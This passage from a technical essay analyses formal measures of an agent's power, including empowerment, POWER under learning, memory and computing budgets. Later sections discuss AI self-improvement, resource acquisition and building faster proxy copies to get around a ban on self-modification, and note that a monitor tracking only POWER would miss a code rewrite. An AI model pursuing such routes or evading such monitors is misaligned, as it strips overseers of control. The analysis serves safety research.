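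An agent's measured influence also depends on what we count as a result. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) measures how much information an option gives about the whole trajectory. If a robot can reach only the kitchen, but by eight different routes, its influence is 0 bits when we count only the final room and 3 bits when we count the route.

### Limits on memory and energy

A variant called impoverished empowerment limits how many action sequences the agent can consider. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2011, partly to make the calculation more plausible as something a mind could do. As Salge and colleagues describe it, the agent examines all short sequences from its present state, keeps the few that contribute most to its empowerment, and repeats the process from the end of each to build longer ones. If several sequences lead to the same place, it keeps only one. Salge and colleagues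 note that a little noise helps, because the agent then prefers sequences that end far apart and are easier to distinguish.

If the agent selects sequences only once and the world is deterministic, limiting how many sequences it can keep cannot reverse the ranking of two states. An agent that can keep eight sequences scores at most 3 bits in any state, so all states with eight or more outcomes tie and the others keep their scores.

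Building sequences in stages can reverse the ranking of two places. Suppose one hall has four doors, three to closets and one to a corridor with 16 rooms. Another hall has four doors that each lead to a passage with two rooms. The first hall offers 19 final places, or 4.2 bits, and the second offers eight, or 3 bits. Suppose also that the agent can keep only two sequences from each place. In the first hall, all four doors look equally useful at the first stage, so the agent may drop the one to the corridor. Even if it keeps that door, it ends up with only three final places, or 1.6 bits. In the second hall it always ends up with four, or 2 bits.

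*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) reports that an earlier algorithm with limited computing resources struggled when a long sequence of actions had to pass through a bottleneck, such as a bridge. The improved version, which searches a tree of possible actions, could handle the bridge. The main evaluation used sequences of only four actions because an exact comparison was too hard to compute for longer ones.

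An agent may also lack the energy to use its options. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* defines empowerment per joule as the information that actions carry divided by the average energy they use, for the distribution of actions that makes this ratio largest. By default, this energy includes all that the agent needs for computing, sensing, communication and movement.

The ratio can grow without limit if waiting uses no energy. Suppose pressing a button uses 1 joule and reliably changes something. An agent that presses it half the time gets 2 bits per joule. If it presses the button one time in 1,000, it gets 11.4 bits per joule, and the ratio keeps growing as it presses less often. The paper therefore recommends choosing the baseline carefully and, preferably, reporting the highest empowerment available at each energy budget.

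An energy budget can reverse the ranking of two rooms. Suppose one room has two buttons that each take 1 joule to press, and another has eight levers that each take 10 joules to pull. Every button and lever has a different effect, and the agent can also wait without using energy. With plenty of energy, the room with buttons scores 1.58 bits and the room with levers scores 3.17. If the agent can spend an average of only 1 joule per action, it can pull a lever at most one time in ten. The room with levers then falls to 0.77 bits, while the room with buttons stays at 1.58.

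Shah and colleagues limit the strength of an agent's actions in a similar way, and also count the actions of other agents as noise. In one simulation, two agents each controlled a pendulum and sought their own empowerment, and an elastic tendon connected the pendulums. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the other back. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright, but each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. An agent's control in a given position therefore depends on which other agents are present. This calculation is still idealized, because the noise comes from the other agent's probing policy, not from what that agent actually does.

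### Estimates from below

In large environments, exact capacity is too expensive to compute, so researchers estimate it. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a variational lower bound, an estimate that can fall short of the true value but cannot exceed it. It relies on the fact that the information an action carries equals our uncertainty about the action before we see the result, minus our uncertainty afterward:

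$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a\mid s,s')\big]\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')\big]$$

H is the uncertainty beforehand, in bits. The true probability p that the agent took action a, given the result s′, is usually unknown, so a learned model q takes its place. The derivation in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the difference between the two sides is the average of log₂(p/q). This average is never negative, and it is 0 only if the model is exactly right.

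Suppose the robot on the landing takes each of the two doors half the time. The true value is 1 bit. If the model assigns 90% probability to the left door when the robot is in the kitchen, and is equally accurate for the study, the estimate is 0.85 bits. An untrained model that always assigns 50% to each door yields 0 bits, the same as for a robot locked in the closet. A robot with a perfect model that uses one door three times as often as the other gets 0.81 bits. We can't tell from the estimate alone whether the robot has few options, uses them unevenly, or has a poor model.

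This ambiguity matters less if q is the agent's own model and we want to know how well the agent understands its influence. If an outside evaluator trains q to measure a person, the errors are the evaluator's and are not evidence about the person. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) lists q as one of three distributions that such a method must learn to control a system, along with the probing distribution and the control policy.

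The estimates can be accurate in simple cases. Mohamed and Rezende compared theirs with exact values in environments of up to 400 states, and the pattern of high and low empowerment matched. Gregor and colleagues trained an agent to change two handwritten digits in a picture. The agent could produce 100 combinations, and the estimate corresponded to 99.5.

However, poor estimates can also change the ranking. Gregor and colleagues found that when their first algorithm reached an unfamiliar state, its model usually failed to infer which option it had followed. The state therefore got a low score, which discouraged the agent from returning, even if the state offered more control. They designed a second algorithm to address this, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that it is biased in environments with chance events and can settle on suboptimal solutions. Gregor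 and colleagues used the second algorithm to compare fixed and reacting agents in the noisy grid worlds, so those numbers may be too low.

Because these estimates are lower bounds, a higher estimate for one state does not prove that its empowerment is higher. To prove that, we also need an upper bound on the other state's empowerment. The landing has two doors, so its empowerment for a single step is at most 1 bit. If the estimate for another room is 1.5 bits, that room has higher empowerment than the landing, however poor the model is. If the estimate is 0.9 bits, either could have higher empowerment.

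## Power while the agent is still learning

An agent that has not found the two rare buttons has less suboptimal POWER in the right room than in the left. If the right room had only 1,000 buttons, the agent would have more suboptimal POWER there after enough practice, so the ranking of the rooms depends on whether we count what the agent could still learn.

We could measure the power of an agent that doesn't know how its environment works by what it can do with its present knowledge, as suboptimal POWER does, by what it could do after learning for as long as its circumstances allow, or by what it could do with full information, as ordinary POWER does. Suppose an agent is trying to open a safe that has 1,000 possible codes, and it has time to try 100 of them. Its chance of opening the safe is 0.1% if it makes one guess, 10% if it tries 100 different codes, and 100% if it already knows the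 code.

### Practice in a simulator

Suppose the agent knows how to reach both end states from the left room. In the right room, it knows how to reach one end state, and two more are hidden behind two of the 1,000 buttons. It can practice in a simulator of the right room that resets after every press, so mistakes cost nothing. If it tries a different button each time and has tried a fraction q of them, it has found each hidden end state with probability of about q. With uniform rewards, the right room is then worth

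$$(1-q)^2\cdot\tfrac12+2q(1-q)\cdot\tfrac23+q^2\cdot\tfrac34\;=\;\tfrac12+\tfrac q3-\tfrac{q^2}{12}$$

The three terms cover finding neither hidden end state, finding one, and finding both. The left room is worth 2/3 throughout.

| Buttons tried | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.667 | 0.593 |
| 586 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 800 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

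The right room overtakes the left when q reaches 2 − √2 (about 0.586), which takes 586 presses. An agent that cannot remember which buttons it has tried, and so pushes them at random, needs about 880 presses.

This calculation ignores the time the agent spends practicing. Suppose it must stay in the right room while it practices and collects that room's reward, which averages 1/2. If it tries all 1,000 buttons before it settles on one, it does better than in the left room only if γ^1000 is above 2/3, so γ must be at least about 0.9996. With a lower γ, an agent that follows this plan does better in the left room, even though a fully informed agent would prefer the right room at any γ above 0.

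### Beliefs as part of the state

Research on exploration provides a precise definition of what an agent could achieve by learning as well as possible. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might work. After every action it sees what happened and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes how to turn uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state of a larger MDP, whose states include the agent's history. In the equivalent version in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which credits the formulation to Duff (2002), each state of the larger MDP combines the ordinary state s with the agent's belief b. The optimal value for a goal R is then

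$$V^*_R(s,b)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,V^*_R(s',b')$$

Here P is the probability of the next state, averaged over all the dynamics the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees s′. This larger process is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent doesn't know the real dynamics, but it knows how each possible observation would change its beliefs, so the larger process has known dynamics and an ordinary optimal policy. That policy explores only when the knowledge is worth the delay.

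Putting this value into the POWER formula gives the power of an ideal learner, or Bayes-adaptive power. When the safe allows only one attempt and the agent doesn't know the code, this equals suboptimal POWER, because the agent has no chance to learn. When the safe allows unlimited attempts, Bayes-adaptive power fully counts the agent's ability to remember which codes have failed, because the agent's beliefs are part of the state.

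The score now falls when the agent lacks information, but it still assumes unlimited computation. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) treats the exact optimal policy as intractable and aims for one that is probably approximately correct. Even the safe has about 10^301 possible belief states, one for each set of codes the agent might have tried, although they are so alike that we can solve this case by hand. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote include beliefs in the state of their grid world, where the agent is unsure only whether each of two sources has food. They store values for beliefs in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations for every position and energy level. Steps of 0.01 would give 10,201. An ideal learner also needs no time to calculate, so it would open a safe whose code is given as the last digits of the billionth prime as easily as one with the code written on the door.

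Bayes-adaptive power also depends on the prior. The ideal learner follows the policy that is best given its initial beliefs, which may be false. If the code is 417 but the learner is nearly certain that it starts with 9, its first 100 attempts will fail. If its prior gives 417 a probability of exactly 0, no observation can raise that probability, and the learner may never try 417. As with subjective empowerment, an evaluator will overestimate such an agent's power unless the calculation uses the true dynamics to predict the results of the agent's actions.

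### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The simulator in the button example let the agent make unlimited mistakes. Suppose instead that a lock jams permanently after three wrong codes. With 1,000 possible codes, a learner has a 3 in 1,000 chance of opening it, however much time it has. The table compares this lock with one that never jams and with a jamming lock with only ten codes.

| What the agent has | 1,000 codes, never jams | 1,000 codes, jams | 10 codes, jams |
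|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one attempt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Time for 100 attempts | 10% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Time for 500 attempts | 50% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Unlimited time | 100% | 0.3% | 30% |
| The code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent has a better chance with the ten-code lock if it has time for fewer than 300 attempts, and with the lock that never jams if it has more time. A measure that assumes full information gives all three locks the same score.

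Learning theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls irreversible mistakes traps, and points out that an algorithm that might face a trap cannot keep its regret low in every environment. Suppose one of two unlabelled buttons opens a safe and the other bolts it permanently. The left button bolts it in one environment, and the right button bolts it in another. A learner that presses the left button first with probability p bolts the safe with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them the probability is 1/2 or more. In that environment the learner loses, on average, at least half of the reward it could have earned, however long it runs.

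One response is to measure only what an agent can still achieve after any mistakes it might make. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) defines a worst-case optimal value, the long-run average reward an agent can still attain with certainty after any finite sequence of actions. For opening the safe, this value is 1 for the lock that never jams and 0 for both locks that jam. The measure is cautious, because the 30% chance of success with ten codes does not raise the value.

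Another response is to give the learner help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm that has pushed an object out of its own reach can ask a human supervisor to put it back. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) mostly follows a default method and asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret approaches zero even in environments with irreversible actions, and it asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. The guarantee assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. In the jamming-lock example, one question to someone who knows the code raises the learner's chance of opening the lock from 0.3% to 100%. A learner's power can therefore depend heavily on who is available to help it.

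### How long learning takes

For environments without traps, theorists have calculated how quickly a good algorithm can learn. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter D of an MDP for this purpose. For each pair of states, they take the average time the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other. The diameter is the longest of these times. In the five-room house, the diameter is infinite because of the locks. If none of the doors locked and the robot could walk back through them, the diameter would be 3, the number of steps from the closet to the kitchen.

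The diameter matters because an agent that explores may end up in a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get back. Auer and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a set of all the MDPs that are plausible given its observations. It picks the one that promises the highest average reward, follows a near-optimal policy for it, and recalculates when it has doubled its experience of some action in some state. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with high probability, at most a constant times

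$$D\,S\,\sqrt{T A\,\log T}$$

Regret per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. To bring it below ε, the algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as D²S²A/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. By this estimate, doubling the diameter or halving ε quadruples the number of steps.

Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below a constant times √(DSAT) in every environment. Their proof uses an MDP with a poor state and a rich one. In the poor state, every action leads to the rich state with a small probability δ, except for one good action with probability δ + ε. To find the good action, a learner must try each action on the order of δ/ε² times. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, this is about 1,000 tries per action. Finding the good action raises the average reward only from 0.50 to about 0.52, so the differences that take longest to learn may matter little for power.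 *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

These bounds cannot be used to compare how much power different states give a very patient agent. As Auer and colleagues note, if the diameter is finite, the best long-run average reward does not depend on where the agent starts, so all states have the same POWER at γ = 1. Large differences in POWER for a patient agent come from choices it cannot reverse, and those make the diameter infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the guarantees to environments where the diameter is infinite because the agent cannot return to some states, but only if it loses nothing in the long run by leaving those states for good.

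The bounds are more useful for comparing environments or estimating whether an agent has time to learn one. They describe the worst case for a learner that starts out knowing only the number of states and actions, so they don't account for what a person already knows about keypads when seeing a new one.

### Information as a source of power

Ordinary POWER doesn't change when an agent learns something. Under the other two standards, information can raise an agent's score as much as a new tool can. An agent facing the lock with 1,000 codes, which jams after three wrong tries, has a 0.3% chance of opening it if it knows none of the digits, 3% if it knows the first, 30% if it knows the first two, and 100% if it knows all three.

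For an ideal learner, free information never lowers the expected score. Let θ be the unknown fact and V(a, θ) the value of action a if θ is true. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a V(a,\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V(a,\theta)\big]$$

The left side is the expected value for an agent that learns θ before it acts, and the right side is the value for an agent that must choose without knowing θ. The inequality holds because an informed agent can always ignore what it has learned. With one attempt at the safe and the goal of opening it, the two sides are 1 and 0.001. But a real agent may do worse with information than without it. If it misreads the first digit on a note, its chance of opening the jamming lock falls from 0.3% to 0.

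The value of a fact depends on the goal. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future reward. If the two doors on the landing have no labels, learning which one leads to the kitchen is worth nothing to a robot that gets the same reward in the kitchen and the study. It is worth 1/2 to a robot that gets a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the study. Averaged over uniform rewards, it is worth 1/6, the difference in expected reward between choosing the better room and choosing at random.

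The two standards differ on when the agent gains this power. Suppose a note with the code is in a drawer beside the jamming lock, and the agent knows it is there. By the standard of present knowledge, the agent's chance of opening the safe is 0.3% until it reads the note. An ideal learner would read the note first, so by that standard the chance is already 100%. If someone removes the note, the ideal learner's chance drops to 0.3%, although the agent knows as much about the code as before. When power is measured by what an agent could learn, gaining or keeping access to information is therefore a way to gain or keep power.

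### Being influenced by what one observes

To learn, an agent must let its observations change what it does. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines this capacity, plasticity, as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions, and empowerment as the information that flows from its actions to its observations. The paper shows that the two are in tension.

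Over any stretch of time, an agent's plasticity (the information flowing from its observations to its actions) and its empowerment (the information flowing from its actions to its observations) add up to the total information that actions and observations share. This total cannot exceed the most that either the observations or the actions can carry, whichever is less. For an agent that sees only whether a light is on or off, each observation carries at most 1 bit, so over 100 steps its plasticity and empowerment together are at most about 100 bits. Abel and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, either one can reach the limit, which forces the other to be 0.

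They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse can learn the most and control the least. At the other end, the mouse has full control of the light and learns nothing from it. The rooms in between mix the two. In a simplified version where the mouse picks on or off and the lever works half the time, the light matches its choice three times in four, so the mouse's influence on the light is only 0.19 bits per step.

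An agent can still learn first and act later under this limit. Abel and colleagues point out that the tension applies to plasticity and empowerment over the same period, and that an agent may alternate between periods of each. For example, someone who reads a safe's code takes in about 10 bits, and can then decide whether the safe opens.

Plasticity also depends on how we model what the agent doesn't know. By Abel and colleagues' definition, every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because no observation could have been different. If the safe's code is fixed, even an agent that reads the code from a note and enters it has zero plasticity. If we model the code as drawn at random, the same agent has positive plasticity. The same choice determines whether empowerment reflects the agent's ignorance of the code. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version based on the agent's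 beliefs or memories, and not only its actions, would solve the problem.

They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, which may include other people. Suppose an agent has one attempt at the safe and always enters the code its mentor gives it. The agent can open the safe only if the mentor is honest, so the mentor can decide whether it opens.

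## Computing time, memory and self-improvement as power

Measures of power that assume an optimal agent give computing speed and memory no value of their own. An ideal learner can use a clue about a safe's code, but it gains nothing from a faster computer because its calculations already take no time or effort. Real agents differ in how fast they calculate and how much they remember, and some can improve both.

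### Why an optimal agent has no use for a computer

Memory adds nothing to POWER. Turner and colleagues rely on the standard result that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Calculation adds nothing either, because it takes no time steps in the model. A better program couldn't help, because the formula already uses the best policy for each reward function.

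New equipment therefore raises POWER only if it changes what the agent can physically bring about. A longer arm may do this by letting a robot reach a new shelf, but a faster processor leaves the robot's possible futures unchanged.

This conflicts with an example in the introduction to Turner and colleagues' paper. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The agent might rationally turn the planet, including everyone on it, into computers. But if a proof exists, an optimal policy simply writes it down. Minsky's agent needs the computers because it has to search for the proof.

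The theorems do cover other resources, such as the steel an optimal agent would still need to build bridges. Turner and colleagues also present optimal policies only as a reasonable way to formalize highly intelligent agents, and they expect later work to extend the theory to learned policies. To cover Minsky's agent, however, that work would have to add a motive that optimal agents lack. Treating a limited agent as optimal exaggerates what it can do and leaves out one of the main reasons it might seek power.

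### More chips, same safe

Suppose a safe with 1,000 possible codes allows one attempt, and the code is the answer to a puzzle printed on the door. Anyone can check a candidate answer by calculation, so the agent has all the information it needs. One chip checks one candidate per second, and the agent has 100 seconds, so it finds the code in time with probability 10% using one chip and 50% using five. These figures ignore the 0.1 percentage points that a final guess would add. POWER is 2/3 in both cases.

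We can give the chips a value by indexing pol, the function that returns the agent's policy for each goal, by the agent's resources. Let pol_c be the function for an agent with computing budget c, and p the probability that this budget is enough to find the code. An agent that wants the safe bolted can always enter a code it has ruled out. With uniform rewards, half of all goals favor each outcome, so for a patient agent

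$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}_c}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\Big[p\cdot\tfrac23+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac13\Big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac p6$$

This gives 0.517 with one chip, 0.583 with five and 0.667 with ten.

Counting the chips can also change which of two rooms gives an agent more power. Suppose an agent with one chip can enter either room. The first has the safe and four spare chips. The second has no spare chips but two safes, each with its own puzzle. The agent gets one attempt in all, and opening one safe bolts the other. The second room has three possible outcomes, so its POWER is 3/4. The same method gives an agent there a score of 1/2 + p/4, where p is its chance of solving the puzzle of whichever safe it prefers.

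| Time available | Room with spare chips | Room with a second safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| 200 seconds | 0.667 | 0.550 |
| 667 seconds | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 seconds | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| POWER (any time) | 0.667 | 0.750 |

The spare chips are worth more than the second safe if the agent has less than about 667 seconds.

To use this repair, an evaluator needs to know what the agent achieves at every budget. For a search through a list, this grows linearly with the budget, but for most real tasks the evaluator would have to measure it. The repair also assumes that the budget stays fixed. Suppose the spare chips are down the hall, and the agent's own chip is idle while it fetches them. If the trip takes t seconds, the agent can check 5(100 − t) candidates, so the trip is worthwhile if it takes less than 80 seconds. This is a small-scale version of Minsky's reason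 for collecting computers. To represent the benefit of the trip, we have to include the agent's chips in the state, as with a memorized code.

### A corridor with a cue

Suppose two identical-looking doors at the end of a corridor lead to a kitchen and a study, and a sign at the corridor's entrance shows which is which. A robot sent to one of the rooms can't see the sign from the doors. Without memory, it enters the correct room half the time, but if it can store a single bit, it does so every time.

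POWER doesn't distinguish the two robots. The MDP's state includes which door leads to the kitchen, so a policy that depends only on the state always picks the right door.

A finite-state controller lets us measure what memory is worth. It is a simple program with m internal states. At each step, it uses its current observation and internal state to pick an action and its next internal state. A controller with m internal states can store log₂ m bits, and one with a single internal state has no memory. If C_m is the set of controllers with at most m internal states, we can define

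$$\text{POWER}_m(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{c\in C_m}V^{c}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\Big]$$

where V is the controller's average value over everything the sign might show. Additional internal states can never lower this score, because a controller can leave them unused.

Now suppose the corridor ends in seven doors to seven different rooms, in random order, and the sign shows the order. When the robot reaches the doors, it can tell one trip from another only by its internal state, so a robot with m internal states can choose among at most m doors. Its best strategy is to read the sign and remember which of those m doors leads to the room it likes most. With uniform rewards and a patient robot, POWER_m is m/(m + 1) for m up to 7, and stays at 7/8 for larger m. The table compares the corridor with a room that has three labelled doors.

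| Internal states | Memory | Corridor with seven doors | Room with three labelled doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 7 or more | 2.8 bits or more | 7/8 | 3/4 |

Ordinary POWER ranks the corridor first, but a robot with one bit of memory has more power in the smaller room. It needs two bits to have more power in the corridor.

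A robot can also use objects outside itself as memory. In the corridor with two doors, suppose a stone lies next to the sign. A robot without internal memory can pick up the stone if the sign points left and leave it if the sign points right. At the doors, it checks whether it is holding the stone. The stone raises the robot's score from 1/2 to 2/3, as much as an internal bit would.

Stones can fall out of a hand, and other people can take them. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) makes the same point about memory in general. Theoretical models typically give agents a perfect record of everything that has happened to them, but a real agent's memory is part of its environment, and the environment can modify it. If something flips the robot's bit one time in ten, the robot enters the wrong room that often, however well it reasons.

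### The best program for a given machine

POWER_m limits the robot's memory but still assumes that the robot uses it perfectly. It is a special case of an older idea that also covers computing time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that perfect rationality is the wrong standard for AI. A perfectly rational agent always does what is best given its information, but calculating which action to choose takes time, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments. They also discuss calculative rationality, the ability to find the right choice eventually. A calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. POWER counts the result of such a calculation and ignores the delay.

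Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality instead. A machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. At the end of a step, the program may have an action ready or may still be calculating. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of what happens when M runs l in a set of environments **E**, each with its own probability. The bounded-optimal program is the best one that the machine can run:

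$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end of the game would run out of time and lose. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores best under tournament conditions, including the time limit.

One of their examples shows how the value of speed depends on the deadline. A program can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single best procedure that can finish in time. With 4 seconds, it scores 0.2, but on a machine twice as fast it could finish the third procedure and score 0.7. With 10 seconds, both machines score 0.7, so the extra speed doesn't help. If the deadline can come at any moment within 10 seconds, Russell and Subramanian calculate a score of 0.25 for running all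 three procedures in order. This is the best possible score on the slower machine, compared with about 0.46 on the faster one.

We could define a machine's power as the score of its best program for each goal, averaged over goals. Chips and memory would then count, but only if the definition covers many environments at once. If the only environment is a safe whose code is always 417, the best program enters 417 immediately and needs no computation. Averaging over many puzzles prevents this only if there are too many answers to store. Russell and Subramanian's example computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, enough to store three-digit answers to about 6.7 million puzzles at 10 bits each. With fewer puzzles than this, a program that looks up the answer does as well with one chip as with five.

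Bounded optimality also does not take into account whether anyone can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal programs for simple machines, such as a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, but they had not found the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. A score based on the best program a machine could run is the same whether its current software is terrible or optimal, so improving the software cannot raise the score, though new hardware can.

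More memory can also be a disadvantage when other agents are involved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, because they can work backward from the last round. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem by Neyman (1985) for players that are finite automata, similar to the controllers above. If the number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an equilibrium with almost complete cooperation exists. Both players could therefore do better than two players with unlimited memory, although neither would gain if only its own memory were reduced.

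### A machine inside its environment

Russell and Subramanian's machine is separate from the environment, so nothing the agent does can damage the machine or add chips to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of this problem, describes the separation as a feature of traditional models of rational action, in which an agent can act on the world from outside and does not need to reason about its own parts. According to the survey, real agents must treat themselves as physical systems whose parts can be modified and can work against each other.

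Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation in two steps. First, they put the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them, while an outside device still does the computing. Then they remove the device, so that the environment computes the agent. If π_t is the agent's program and memory at step t, the value of what has happened before step t is

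$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t, u is the utility of the history so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The environment determines how much computing the agent gets, so the formula contains no separate actions and no time limit. The only choice is the initial program π₁, which can have at most a fixed number of bits. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

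Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for each step that a pattern inside it, its "heart," survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to avoid or defend against them. If the grid contained something that made the agent's cells compute faster, a program that acquired it could score higher. The framework would therefore need no special rule for an agent that acquires more computer chips.

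Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the equation in this approach would be hard to solve, partly because we know so little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. They also note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact, and that the agent's actions become harder to reason about. Without separate actions and observations, we can't calculate empowerment until we decide which cells count as the agent. Averaging over goals again raises the problem of the single-minded expert, because the initial program stays the same when the evaluator changes u. The program gets credit for many goals only if it somehow contains information about which one applies.

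Orseau and Ring also point out that if the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. An example is a safe that opens for everyone except one particular program. No amount of computing power would help that program, but a slightly different program running on the same chips could open the safe.

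### The case for self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts this. The main reason, given in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient or learns faster will perform better forever.

The value of self-improvement depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but could instead spend n steps earning nothing while it improves itself, and earn 1 + g per step from then on. The improvement is worthwhile if γⁿ(1 + g) is above 1. With γ at 0.999, doubling the reward is worth up to 692 steps, and raising it by 10% is worth up to 95.

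Omohundro adds that self-modification is risky, because a change could subtly alter the system's goals and make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. He therefore expects systems to study themselves carefully before making changes. In the example, if an altered goal would make all future rewards worthless to the present agent, a free 10% improvement is worthwhile only when the risk of altering the goal is below 1 in 11.

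He also argues that agents will try to remove their own irrationalities, provided the improvement doesn't take too many resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and other people could exploit this. An agent that never meets anyone who could exploit such a flaw has little reason to fix it. Likewise, five chips are no more useful than one to an agent whose mentor will tell it the code.

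None of this applies to an optimal agent, whose value is already the maximum. If an AI system rewrote its own code, its POWER would stay the same, so a monitor that tracked only POWER would not detect the rewrite. Suboptimal POWER would rise if the new code led to better policies.

The system might also build a faster copy of itself on another computer. Omohundro mentions proxy agents as one way around a ban on self-modification. Building the copy would leave the original's code unchanged, but the original's score would still rise if its policies used the copy. An evaluator therefore has to examine both the system's own code and what the system can get other programs to do.

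### Resources in a formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical model of Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims that agents with very different goals will acquire resources. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions. The agent allocates its resources among them, and the resources in a region determine which actions it can take there. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

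Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region but could extract resources there without any permanent loss. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

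In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose a region it doesn't care about has four bits, and the regions it does care about contain ten 0s, all equally important. The agent burns the four bits and uses the energy to turn four 0s into 1s. It then burns three of the remaining 0s to flip the other three, so it gains seven 1s. Without the four bits, it would have gained five.

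Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent takes the best feasible strategy, so resources expand what it can do but never help it decide. The agent therefore has no reason to seize computers to think with, though it does have a reason to seize energy. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that modeling bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning mathematical facts that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational.

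They mention one way, which they call somewhat ad hoc, to represent computing power in the existing model. The agent's actions would normally have effects only once every hundred turns, but certain resources would let it act more often. However, this doesn't reproduce the example with the chips. An optimal agent that can act only once in 100 seconds uses that action to enter the right code, so additional speed lets it open the safe sooner but doesn't change whether it succeeds. Acting more often is a different ability from working out what to do. Tarsney's more recent theory (2025) has the same gap.

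### Choosing improvements with limited means

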